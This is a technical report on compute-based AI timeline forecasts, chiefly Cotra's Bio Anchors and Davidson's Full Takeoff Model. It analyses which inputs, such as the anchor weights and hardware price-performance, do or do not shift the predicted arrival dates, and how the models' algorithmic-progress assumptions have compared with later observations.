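# Inputs That Barely Change the Arrival Dates in Compute-Based AI Timeline Models

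## How compute-based models produce a date, and how sensitivity is measured

A compute-based AI timeline model forecasts the year in which AI will reach a stated milestone, such as being able to do all the cognitive work that people now do for pay. The modeller estimates how much computation training such a system would take, then projects when a developer will be able to use that much computation in a single training run. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report established this approach. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) extended it into the Full Takeoff Model (FTM), which adds AI's own effect on research and the economy. Both reports came from Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving.

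These models carry weight in policy debate. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that compute-centric models and prediction markets now have central estimates in the 2030s. They want such models to face the kind of adversarial checking that climate models get, including "transparent sensitivity analyses". In a sensitivity analysis, the modeller changes an input and sees how far the output moves. In timeline models, some of the inputs that people argue over at length hardly move the date, mostly because of the arithmetic.

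### The date formula

Researchers measure a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations by a computer. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, so effective compute multiplies the physical FLOP by the efficiency of the software relative to a base year. In Davidson's example, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. *GATE* (2025), which describes a model of AI automation from the research institute Epoch AI, makes the same adjustment because each real FLOP grows "more potent" as algorithms improve.

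For the largest training run at a given time, the identity is:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP/$ × dollars spent

FLOP/$ is hardware price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so the growth rates of the three factors add. Growth is easiest to measure in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. A quantity that doubles every *d* years grows by about 0.30/*d* OOMs a year.

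Davidson's 2023 projections add three growth rates for the period after investors "wake up" to AI's value. This version leaves out any help from AI itself. Software efficiency doubles about every 2.2 years, or 0.14 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. FLOP/$ and world spending on AI computation each double about every three years, adding another 0.10 OOMs a year apiece. The three rates sum to 0.34, and Davidson puts the total at roughly 0.4. Growth can temporarily reach about 0.7 OOMs a year because a developer can also use a rising share of the world's chips for its largest training run.

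Now let C be the effective compute of today's largest run, R the training requirement and g the growth rate in OOMs per year. After t years the logarithm (base ten) of effective compute is log C + gt. It reaches log R when

t = (log R − log C)/g

Davidson's median for AI that can perform all cognitive tasks is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and he cites a large run of 3×10²⁴ FLOP. Using these values as R and C gives a distance of 11.5 OOMs. At 0.5 OOMs a year, covering that distance takes 23 years, so starting from 2023 gives a date in the mid-2040s.

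Raising the requirement R tenfold, or by one OOM, adds one to the numerator and delays arrival by 1/g years, which is two years here. Two estimates of R that differ by a factor of two give arrival dates about seven months apart.

Changing one of the growth components by a small amount δ turns g into g + δ and moves the date by about −tδ/g. If a component speeds up by 0.05 OOMs a year, the formula brings arrival forward by 2.3 years (2.1 with exact division). Because the shift is proportional to t, the same change in growth moves a distant milestone further than a near one. The effect of a given percentage change in a component also depends on its share of total growth. A component that supplies a fifth of all growth must grow 50% faster to shorten the wait by about a tenth.

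Faster overall growth shrinks both effects, and growth has been faster than in the 2023 figures. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times a year, or 0.54 OOMs a year from software alone. That is more than Davidson's total for all three components once the share of chips stops rising. At g = 1, an extra OOM in the requirement delays the arrival date by one year instead of two.

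The formula assumes that g stays constant and that its components move independently, and both assumptions are shaky. In the theoretical model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so algorithmic progress depends on the growth of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute in that model also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon (the length of task that a system can complete). A slowdown in chips or spending would then slow software progress too, delaying the date by more than the δ for hardware alone implies. The paper calls this assumption about algorithmic progress contestable. The assumption rules out, for example, a runaway software feedback loop without any growth in compute.

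### Bio Anchors and the Full Takeoff Model

Bio Anchors comes close to the bare formula. Cotra estimated R as a probability distribution based on several biological comparisons, ranging from the computation in one human lifetime of learning to that in all of evolution. Bio Anchors then projects the three growth components. As Davidson describes it, FLOP/$ and software efficiency each double every 2.5 years, while spending on the largest run rises to about $200 billion and then grows 3% a year. The median year for transformative AI is 2053. Once spending has levelled off, those rates add up to about 0.25 OOMs a year, so each further OOM in the requirement should delay the date by four years. In Davidson's side-by-side comparison, raising the requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP does delay the Bio Anchors date by twelve years, from 2050 to 2062.

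The FTM keeps the requirement but replaces the fixed trends with a simulated economy. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three core production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and effective compute. One parameter sets how easily plentiful AI work on some tasks can make up for scarce human work on others. Another sets how easily cognitive work as a whole can make up for scarce capital or, in software research, scarce computing power for experiments. At every time step, the program calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and the share of cognitive tasks that AI can therefore perform. In the best-guess scenario, 10³² effective FLOP is enough for 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and 10³⁶ is enough for all of them. The ratio between the two, here four OOMs, is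 the effective FLOP gap. AI then takes over those tasks in the economy and in research, which speeds up output and progress and makes the next training run larger than it would otherwise have been. Once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks, investors take notice and investment grows faster.

The milestone in the FTM is the year when AI could readily automate 100% of cognitive tasks. "Readily" means that the switch would be profitable and would take organisations less than a year, and there must also be enough computing power to run all the AI workers. The median year is 2043, ten years before the Bio Anchors median, although the milestone is somewhat more demanding and the distribution over training requirements nearly the same. In the best-guess comparison, Davidson credits about six years of the difference to systems that speed up progress before full automation and about two to faster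 growth in spending. Some other features of the FTM push the date later. (The median in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* is 2045, from a slightly different version.)

The one-line formula approximates the FTM fairly well despite the model's many feedback loops. When Davidson lowered the median of the training-requirement distribution from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP and reran the simulations, the median year for full automation fell from 2043 to 2034. That is 1.9 years per OOM, which matches the formula for g a little above 0.5.

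### One input at a time, or all at once

The easiest way to test an input is to vary it across its range while keeping all the others at their best guesses. The code in Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* (FTM) does this. Each input has a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value, where aggressive means AI goes from partial to full automation faster. The program runs the model at each value of one input, does the same for every other input, and sorts the inputs by how much the output changed.

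One-at-a-time analysis is easy to read and isolates the effect of a single disagreement, but its results depend on the baseline. Even in the simple date formula, an extra OOM in R delays the date by two years when g is 0.5 and by one year when g is 1. Results from the FTM also depend on the baseline. The discussion thread *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* concerns the exponent that sets how much research effort is wasted through duplication. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.1, which means much more waste, delays full automation by five years at the best-guess settings. One participant found a delay of two years at the aggressive settings and three years at settings of their own choosing.

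An input can also have little effect near the baseline but matter when other inputs change. The FTM caps spending on the largest training run at about 1% of world GDP, and in Davidson's simulations AI usually becomes able to perform all cognitive tasks before spending reaches that cap. In those runs, raising the cap doesn't change the arrival date. If the training requirement were much higher, the cap might limit spending for years, but a test that varies one input at a time around the best guess would not detect this.

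The same is true outside AI forecasting. Of the 18 economics and finance papers in the review *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), eight used one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis and five used global methods, which vary all inputs together. Sixteen of the 18 had nonlinear models, in which an input's effect can depend on the starting values.

The usual remedy is Monte Carlo analysis, in which the modeller runs the model many times, drawing all the inputs at random from their assumed ranges each time, to get a distribution of dates. For the FTM, Davidson used 10,000 runs. Half the probability for each input lay between its conservative and best-guess values, and half between its best-guess and aggressive values. He also correlated some inputs, so that a run with fast-growing investment in software tended to have fast-growing investment in hardware. If a draw implied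 that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development, he drew again (though not for the training requirement). The resulting dates for full automation are very spread out, with a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2043, 80% by 2070, and more than a 10% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100.

A distribution like that shows how uncertain the forecast is without showing which inputs are to blame. For that one needs a further step, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a clear example of it. The model there concerns a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with no growth in computing hardware or human researchers. Such an explosion requires two rates of return to exceed one: a return on efficiency (how much research AI does per unit of compute) and a return on capability (how many research tasks it can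 do at all). Tadepalli drew six inputs 200,000 times and computed for each input x its first-order Sobol index:

S = 1 − E[Var(Y | x)] / Var(Y)

Here Y is 1 if the explosion happens and 0 if it does not. The index is the share of the variance in Y that one would expect to remove by learning x exactly without learning anything about the other inputs. The growth rate of efficiency scored 45%. Learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% must come from interactions between efficiency growth and the other inputs, which a one-at-a-time analysis cannot measure.

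The growth rate of AI's time horizon is at the bottom of Tadepalli's table, with a sensitivity index that rounds to zero, even though the return on capability rises in direct proportion to it. An explosion requires the returns on capability and efficiency to both exceed one. The return on efficiency is the lower of the two in 80% of the draws, so a higher return on capability seldom changes the outcome. These figures concern whether an explosion occurs, so none of them carries over to an arrival date, but the mechanism is general.

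Monte Carlo results depend heavily on the input ranges. An input with a narrow range will have a small index, however strongly the model responds to it. The correlations between inputs are also guesses, and Davidson thinks he set his too high, which stretches the tails. Sampling also can't test the assumptions that every run shares. All 10,000 FTM runs assume that some amount of compute would have been enough with 2020 algorithms, that data is never a separate constraint, and that companies deploy AI without delay.

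### Davidson's ranking of the inputs

Davidson published a one-at-a-time ranking for the FTM, which moves each input from its conservative to its aggressive value. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, the announcement of the model's website, describes it as "a superficial sensitivity analysis". The seven inputs at the top, in order, are:

1. the training requirement for AI that can perform all cognitive tasks
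2. the effective FLOP gap
3. the parallelisation penalty, or how much faster research goes when the effort behind it doubles
4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier it is to automate hardware and software research than the rest of the economy
6. how far the tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back research
7. how far longer thinking by a finished model can make up for a smaller training run

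This ranking is about takeoff speed, the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate 100%. Epoch AI's code sorts the inputs only by how much they change this interval, so an input missing from the list can still matter for timelines. For example, an input that brought both milestones forward by five years would rank last, because the interval between them would stay the same.

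With the training requirement fixed, narrowing the effective FLOP gap makes takeoff faster because there is less ground to cover between 20% and 100% automation. But full automation arrives later because, as the full *Takeoff speeds report* explains, earlier systems then do less to accelerate AI development. The "aggressive" setting for takeoff therefore gives a later date. The order of the list also doesn't show how much each input affects the date. Thinking time is seventh, yet including that trade-off in the FTM brings the best-guess date forward by about five years, while a faster assumption about software progress would bring it forward by two to five.

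### What counts as insensitive

In this report, an arrival date is insensitive to an input if varying that input across the values informed people defend shifts the date only slightly compared with the spread of the model's own forecast.

The size of a shift in the arrival date is judged here against the uncertainty already in the forecast. In the FTM's main Monte Carlo run, the middle 60% of the probability for full automation runs from 2033 to 2070. Compared with that 37-year range, a two-year shift is small, but a ten-year shift is not. With the lower training requirements, the range narrows to 2029 to 2044, so a two-year shift is more significant. Even a shift that is small by this measure may matter a great deal to someone who has to make a decision by 2030.

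Sensitivity should be tested over the range of values that modellers and their critics have argued for, because any input seems unimportant if it is varied only slightly, and many change a forecast drastically at values nobody believes. Any claim about sensitivity also has to specify the model and the milestone, since an input that doesn't affect the date of full automation in the FTM may still determine how fast takeoff goes.

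## The weights given to the middle biological anchors

Bio Anchors gets its training requirement from six comparisons with biology, and much of the early argument about the model was over how far to trust each one. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander concluded that this argument hadn't mattered much, because if you keep only the most plausible anchor, the one in the middle, "the model's estimates barely change". He is right about the median date. His claim is less accurate for the tails, and it fails for some changes to the weights that Cotra herself thought defensible.

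### The six anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated the minimum computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI) with the algorithms of 2020. She defined TAI roughly as AI that could make the world economy grow ten times as fast. Each anchor gives a probability distribution for this minimum, and the anchor's weight is her probability that the true minimum is about where the anchor predicts.

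| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | Brain-like model, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3×10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Brain-like model, feedback within hours or days | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
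| Long-horizon neural network | Brain-like model, feedback within months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | not estimated | 10% |

Cotra calculated the two extreme anchors, lifetime and evolution, by multiplying estimated rates of computation by lengths of time. For the lifetime anchor, she multiplied 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain by a billion seconds to get 10²⁴ FLOP, then raised the result by three orders of magnitude to allow for the state of architectures and algorithms in 2020. She then discounted amounts of computation that companies could already afford, since somebody would presumably have built the system already if those amounts were enough. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. For the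 evolution anchor, she assumed that the average ancestor was something like a nematode worm, running at 10⁴ FLOP per second, and that 10²¹ of them were alive at any moment over 10¹⁶ seconds.

The neural network anchors all start from the same model. It uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times Cotra's central estimate for the brain, and has about 3×10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The anchors differ in their effective horizon length, which Epoch AI explains as the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change to the system has made it better or worse. This takes almost no data if the task is guessing the next word in a sentence, but might take years of experience if the task is running a company.

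Horizon length enters the training requirement as a plain multiplier:

training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

Horizons are measured in seconds of experience for a model running at human speed, and the number of data points grows with the number of parameters. Cotra's example is a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She assumes that it is between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size, with three billion parameters, 10¹¹ FLOP per second and a horizon of one hour. It needs about 6.5×10¹⁰ data points, so training takes about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, which she priced at $200 million. With a horizon of one second, the same run would be 3,600 times cheaper.

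Cotra's three bands of horizon length each span three orders of magnitude, with medians of 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and about a year. The resulting training compute requirements rise by about three and a half orders of magnitude from one band to the next.

Cotra's case for long horizons rests on how quickly people learn. AlphaStar, an AI that plays the strategy game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 years' worth of play, while professionals reach a similar level in a few years. She thought a transformative system would need something like the human ability to pick up new skills. Natural selection tuned that ability over generations lasting months or years, so a developer might need feedback over similar periods to train an AI to have it.

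But there are ways round this. Human overseers can reward behaviour they expect to pay off later, developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and string them together, and some skills learned on short problems carry over to long ones. OpenAI's system learned to play Dota well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match lasts about twenty. Cotra judged that such methods could plausibly shorten a horizon of months by two or three OOMs, which would put it in the medium band, and that a cut of five or six was less plausible.

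The genome anchor has the same long horizon but a smaller model, with 750 million parameters. Cotra was sceptical of it because, if so few parameters were enough, training the video-game learner would cost a little over $2 million, and she thought somebody would have done it already.

### Why the median stays put

The weights on either side of the medium-horizon anchor are equal. The anchors that require less compute have 5 + 20 + 10 = 35%, and those that require more, together with "none of these", have 15 + 10 + 10 = 35%. The overall median therefore falls in the middle of the medium-horizon anchor's range, at about 10³⁵ FLOP, compared with 3×10³⁴ for that anchor alone. (Davidson's 10³⁶ is for AI that can do all cognitive tasks, which he assumes takes one OOM more than TAI.) Using only the medium-horizon anchor lowers the median by about half an OOM.

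For smaller changes there is a convenient rule. Half of the probability lies below the old median. Move a share Δp from below it to above it, and only ½ − Δp remains below. The new median has to be far enough up to take in the missing Δp. If f is the probability per OOM near the median, then

shift in the median ≈ Δp / f

Cotra's weights give a rough value for f. The range from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP contains the upper half of the short-horizon anchor, the lower half of the long-horizon anchor, and most of the genome and medium-horizon anchors. Their weights add up to 10 + 7.5 + 10 + 30 = 57.5 percentage points over seven OOMs, or about 8 points per OOM.

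Suppose someone reads the evidence on learning more pessimistically than Cotra did and moves 10 percentage points of weight from the short-horizon to the long-horizon anchor. This halves the short-horizon weight and raises the long-horizon weight by two thirds. The median requirement rises by about 0.10/0.08, or 1.25 OOMs. The true shift is somewhat smaller because the distributions are wide, so a little of the short-horizon anchor already lay above the median and some of the long-horizon anchor lies below it.

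The evolution anchor probably attracted more ridicule than any other. Dropping it and dividing its 10 percentage points among the other anchors in proportion to their weights lowers the median by only about 0.6 orders of magnitude, because half of those points still end up above the old median.

Moving weight between two anchors on the same side of the median hardly changes the median, because almost no probability crosses it. This is true of shifting 5 points from the short-horizon to the lifetime anchor, or 10 from the long-horizon to the evolution anchor, though such shifts do change the tails. Alexander's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, gives the report's headline forecast as a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra gave 10% weight to the possibility that the requirement exceeds the evolution anchor, and assumed that TAI would not arrive this century if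 it did. That 10% makes up nearly half of the probability left over after 2100. She thought 25% would also be defensible. Taking the extra 15 points from the long-horizon and evolution anchors would leave the median where it is but could cut the chance of TAI by 2100 by more than ten points.

### From orders of magnitude to years

Davidson ran both models at three training requirements. The Bio Anchors dates are for TAI and the FTM dates for full automation.

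| Training requirement (FLOP) | Effective FLOP gap in the FTM | Bio Anchors | FTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 3 OOMs | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 4 OOMs | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 6 OOMs | 2062 | 2050 |

In Bio Anchors, each extra OOM in the compute requirement delays arrival by a little over two years below 10³⁶ FLOP and by four years above it. In the FTM, the delay is two years throughout. The FTM column makes the model look slightly more stable than it is, because the gap widens as the requirement rises, and a wider gap makes full automation arrive earlier. If the gap were fixed, the FTM dates would be further apart.

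Moving 10 percentage points of weight from short to long horizons delays TAI by about five years in Bio Anchors and full automation by about two and a half years in the FTM. Five years is noticeable, but it is small compared with the almost seventy years between the 10% and 80% marks of Cotra's forecast. If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, as it has lately, the same change causes a delay of about fifteen months.

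Bio Anchors also reduces the effect of the weights by allowing more algorithmic improvement for the anchors that require more compute. By 2100, the long-horizon requirement can fall by four orders of magnitude and the short-horizon requirement by only two, so the anchors move closer together over the forecast.

### When the weights do matter

The Δp/f rule only works for modest changes. Cotra put the chance that the compute in the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough at 80%, but wrote that she could see how someone might say one third. That drastic reweighting would put two thirds of the probability on the evolution anchor or higher compute requirements, and would raise the median by at least three OOMs, to somewhere near or beyond 10³⁸ FLOP. At four years per OOM, Bio Anchors would then put TAI in the 2060s.

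The claim also doesn't cover someone who rejects the mixture and commits to one view of horizon length. Cotra called horizon length "currently my biggest source of uncertainty" and thought that differing intuitions about it explained much of the disagreement she met over timelines. In one of her toy calculations, a share *q* of the training data goes to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to a horizon of 32 years. The effective horizon is 4.4 years if *q* is 0.2 and 15 minutes if *q* is 0.8. These are more than five OOMs apart, and nobody in 2020 had data that could determine *q*.

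Davidson's rerun of the FTM, with the median requirement lowered from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, tests a shift of about that size. The later dates move much further than the median:

| Chance of full automation | Median requirement 10³⁶ | Median requirement 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2029.6 | 2027.0 |
| 50% | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
| 80% | 2070.3 | 2044.1 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 2054.9 |

By the Δp/f rule, a shift of five OOMs corresponds to about 40 percentage points of weight changing sides. The rule isn't accurate that far out, but Cotra had only 35 points above the medium-horizon anchor, so the estimate still shows how large the shift is. It would take a different belief about how hard the problem is, not an adjustment of one weight from 20% to 15%.

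### The critics and the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, held a different belief. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is a series of imagined conversations, starting with one with the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* projected human-level AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky argues that people have been deriving dates from biology for decades and that the method has never worked. In a later conversation, with an imagined spokesman for Open Philanthropy, he remarks that the new estimate is ten trillion times the single-brain figure that earlier forecasters had anchored on.

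He didn't think the computation used by brains or by evolution is good evidence of how much an engineered system needs. He also expected a paradigm change, which a steady rate of algorithmic progress can't represent. If deep learning wouldn't produce transformative AI until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better first. On this view, the Bio Anchors median is too late, and changing the weights on the six anchors wouldn't fix it.

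The report already contained part of an answer. Cotra meant each anchor as a range of computation, not a design, so any training run that succeeded with an amount in that range would count for it, whatever the method. She was most confident about an upper limit, giving a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's amount of computation or less would be enough. She reasoned that machine learning had matched several evolved abilities, such as recognising objects, with vastly less computation than evolution used, and that evolution was wasteful because its populations were far larger than the search required and its signal of success was noisy.

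This is a decent defence of the upper end of the distribution. It supports the median less well, because the median depends on how the 90% is divided among the anchors, and Cotra acknowledged that she based that division on intuitions that differ from person to person. Alexander reports that by 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040.

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, complained that the model, for all its detail, rested on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. That complaint about hardware has held up less well than the broader suspicion that an elaborate model can depend on one or two parameters its maker has hardly studied. Nostalgebraist also briefly mentioned another possible example of such a parameter, the rate of algorithmic progress.

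### What made the forecast late

The large error was in the forecast of algorithmic progress. According to the figures in Alexander's retrospective, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, and it has grown 10.7-fold. Their spending and hardware forecasts were fairly close, but algorithms became three times as efficient each year instead of improving by about 30%, as they had expected. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for roughly three quarters of the underestimate.

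Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Her main evidence was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for TAI, reasoning that researchers can't directly optimise for a system nobody has built. Even without that adjustment, her estimate would have been 0.23 OOMs a year, against an actual 0.48. Alexander points to later research in which measured progress varies tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching an old image classifier was an easy task.

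The date formula lets us compare the effect of this error with the effect of changing the anchors. A requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP is twelve OOMs above the 10²³ FLOP of GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. Closing that gap takes 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Bio Anchors gives a later date than this calculation because its growth slows down. Changing the anchors would bring the date forward by the same ten years only if it lowered the requirement by about 5.5 OOMs, to below the median of the short-horizon anchor.

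The short- and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, more than half of the total distance of twelve, so Alexander goes too far when he adds that the differences between horizon lengths hardly register. The anchors barely change the arrival date because Cotra's weights are balanced.

He also thinks that all three horizon lengths were probably wrong. Existing systems had already mastered tasks that take people seconds and were making progress on tasks that take hours. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guessed that AI would need to handle tasks of several weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development. But replacing Cotra's 8.8 hours with a month would raise the compute requirement by about two OOMs and make the forecast later, so that error can't explain why the forecast was already too late. The comparison is also loose, because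 time horizons measure finished systems, while Cotra's horizon is a property of the training data. If a model trained largely on short-horizon prediction can complete tasks lasting hours, that is, if anything, evidence for her lower-compute anchors.

Bio Anchors' treatment of uncertainty helped hide the problem. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the model uses fixed values for algorithmic efficiency and the halving time of compute prices. He thought this made the forecast overconfident, and he correctly expected algorithms to improve faster than the model assumed. The anchors had wide distributions, so they seemed to be the source of the uncertainty. A formal sensitivity analysis of the model as Cotra built it would have given algorithmic progress a score of zero, because it had no range.

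None of this shows that the anchors were right. Researchers can measure growth in effective compute year by year, but they can't observe the training requirement until some system meets it. The best available check comes from John Crox, whose 2025 update of the FTM supplied Alexander's growth figures. Alexander credits those figures with bringing the model's date for full automation to about 2030, but Crox also lowered the requirement. Faster growth alone moved the date from 2040, the default in the interactive version, to late 2034. Lowering only the requirement, from 10³⁶ to 2×10³² FLOP, moved it to 2032. With both changes, the central estimate was late 2028, and 2030 is the average across his scenarios.

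Crox based his lower requirement on what AI systems could do in 2024 rather than on biology. He guessed that they could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, then used the FTM's assumptions about how automation rises with effective compute to work out what 100% would take. He admits that the 2.5% is hard to ground in data. If it is roughly right, the original requirement was nearly four OOMs too high, which mattered about as much as the error in the growth rates. Each OOM he took off the requirement brought full automation forward by 2.2 years at the original growth rates and 1.6 years at the faster ones.

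## The rate at which computing hardware gets cheaper

Cotra's and Davidson's hardware forecasts turned out fairly close, but people still argue a good deal about hardware. Published estimates of the doubling time of FLOP/$ range from a year and a half to more than four years. Researchers disagree about which chips and which kinds of arithmetic to count, and nobody is sure how much chips can improve before they reach physical limits. At the growth rates of the past few years, even the widest disagreement about the doubling time moves the date of full automation by only about a year. That would change if spending on chips stopped growing.

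### Measuring FLOP/$

Epoch AI's latest estimate is that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation, which is a doubling every 1.7 years, or 0.17 OOMs a year. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66%, or doubling times of 2.3 to 1.4 years. For each quarter, Epoch added up the computing performance of all the chips sold across 24 models and divided it by their total price. FLOP/$ rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The estimate is based on only twelve quarters of data, which include one big change of chip generation, so the trend could look rather different in a year or two.

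The older figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* come from 470 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) released between 2006 and 2021.

| Chips covered | Doubling time | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| All GPUs released 2006–2021 | 2.46 years | 0.12 |
| GPUs common in machine learning research | 2.07 years | 0.15 |
| GPUs with the best FLOP/$ in each month | 2.95 years | 0.10 |
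| AI chips bought 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 0.17 |

The older study described a doubling time below two years or above three as implausible. The new central estimate is below two years, but the two studies measure different things. The older one counted every GPU model once, while the new one weights each chip by how much money went into it.

Number formats cause some of the disagreement. A chip can do more operations per second if it stores each number with fewer bits, and neural networks tolerate the loss of precision. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses only 32-bit arithmetic so that old and new chips are comparable, but this leaves out much of what newer GPUs do well. A 2019 analysis by Bergal found a doubling time of 4.4 years in 32-bit arithmetic, 3.0 years in 16-bit, and 1.8 years in a 16-bit mode that multiplies and adds in one step. Epoch AI suspected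 that the last figure came from having only nine data points, and found no significant difference between the 32-bit and 16-bit trends in its own data. For the new estimate, the researchers multiply operations per second by the number of bits, so that lower precision alone doesn't count as an improvement.

Changing the number format gives a one-off gain. Moving a training run from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic lets the same hardware do about twice as many operations per second, a gain of 0.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs). If effective compute grows by one OOM a year, that brings the arrival date forward by less than four months.

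Most disputes over prices also affect where FLOP/$ starts more than how fast it grows. One example is whether to average in Google's chips. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI uses what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch uses what those companies pay their manufacturers. Counted this way, Google's TPU v6e gives 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300.

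Chips' rated performance also differs from their performance in use. Based on specifications and price, Blackwell chips offer about 1.8 to 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the previous generation. The think tank IFP estimates that their advantage is 1.5 times in training and ranges from none to five times in running finished models. Purchase prices also don't reflect swings in rental prices. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that renting a GPU for an hour became about 30% more expensive this year.

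### Extrapolating a trend or modelling research

Bio Anchors assumes that the trend in hardware progress continues. Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years was longer than the one or two years of Moore's law but shorter than the three or four years she saw in the data for 2008 to 2018. Epoch AI later found almost exactly the same doubling time for all GPUs.

Davidson wanted to know how a surge in investment would affect FLOP/$, so he had to model what makes it grow. His *Takeoff speeds report* divides growth in the world's computing power into more chips and better chips. It makes what he calls a "bold assumption" that more chips account for all the growth in spending and better chips for all the growth in FLOP/$. This amounts to assuming that the price of a chip stays constant, but chip prices have risen. According to Epoch AI, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars as Nvidia's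 P100 did at its launch in 2016, for roughly 200 times the performance. Davidson thought his assumption gave too little credit to better chips, but guessed that the net effect on his results was fairly small.

Both sources of growth appear in recent sales. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the chipmaker Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the total computing power of those shipments doubled. Most of the increase came from the extra chips, and the rest from chips that were about 20% more powerful on average.

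In the FTM, better chips come from research. One parameter, r, says how many times FLOP/$ doubles when the cumulative research effort doubles once. Davidson estimates it from history, then applies it to the research effort he expects after investors wake up:

future growth of FLOP/$ = past growth of FLOP/$ × (future growth of research inputs ÷ past growth of research inputs)

If research inputs start growing twice as fast as before, FLOP/$ eventually grows twice as fast too. (Duplicated research effort doesn't change this ratio, but it lengthens the lag.) The FTM's forecast still depends on the disputed doubling times, because its formula includes the past growth of FLOP/$. If chips have improved a fifth faster than Davidson assumed, the forecast growth rate should also be a fifth higher.

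An interactive model that Epoch AI built in 2023 is closer to Bio Anchors. It extrapolates the speed of the best GPUs and adds gains from specialising chips for AI. Converting operations per second into FLOP/$ also depends on how long a chip stays in use, which the researchers assume to be 1.2/(*a* + 0.1) years, where *a* is the annual improvement in speed. Chips last three years if new ones are 30% faster each year, and twelve years if new ones are no faster. A slowdown in hardware progress is therefore partly offset, because owners get up to four times as many operations out of each chip before replacing it.

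### One disagreement in two settings

Suppose a developer has to increase effective compute by 10 OOMs to reach some milestone, and two forecasters disagree only about hardware. One thinks FLOP/$ doubles every two years (0.15 OOMs a year), and the other thinks it doubles every three (0.10). The gap between their predicted dates depends on how fast spending and algorithms grow.

| Growth from spending and algorithms | Wait if FLOP/$ doubles every 2 years | Wait if it doubles every 3 years | Difference |
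|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 OOMs a year | 9.1 years | 9.5 years | 0.4 years |
| 0.20 OOMs a year | 28.6 years | 33.3 years | 4.8 years |

The disagreement about chips is the same in both rows, but it matters eleven times as much in the second. If the distance is D and the forecasters' total growth rates are g₁ and g₂, their dates differ by

D/g₁ − D/g₂ = D(g₂ − g₁)/(g₁g₂)

The two growth rates multiply each other in the denominator, so when total growth triples, the difference shrinks to about a ninth.

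The same pattern holds for the widest disagreement among the older estimates, between the Median Group's 2018 doubling time of 1.5 years and Bergal's 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic. The arrival dates they produce differ by only 1.1 years in the fast setting, but by twelve years in the slow setting.

### Growth assumed and growth observed

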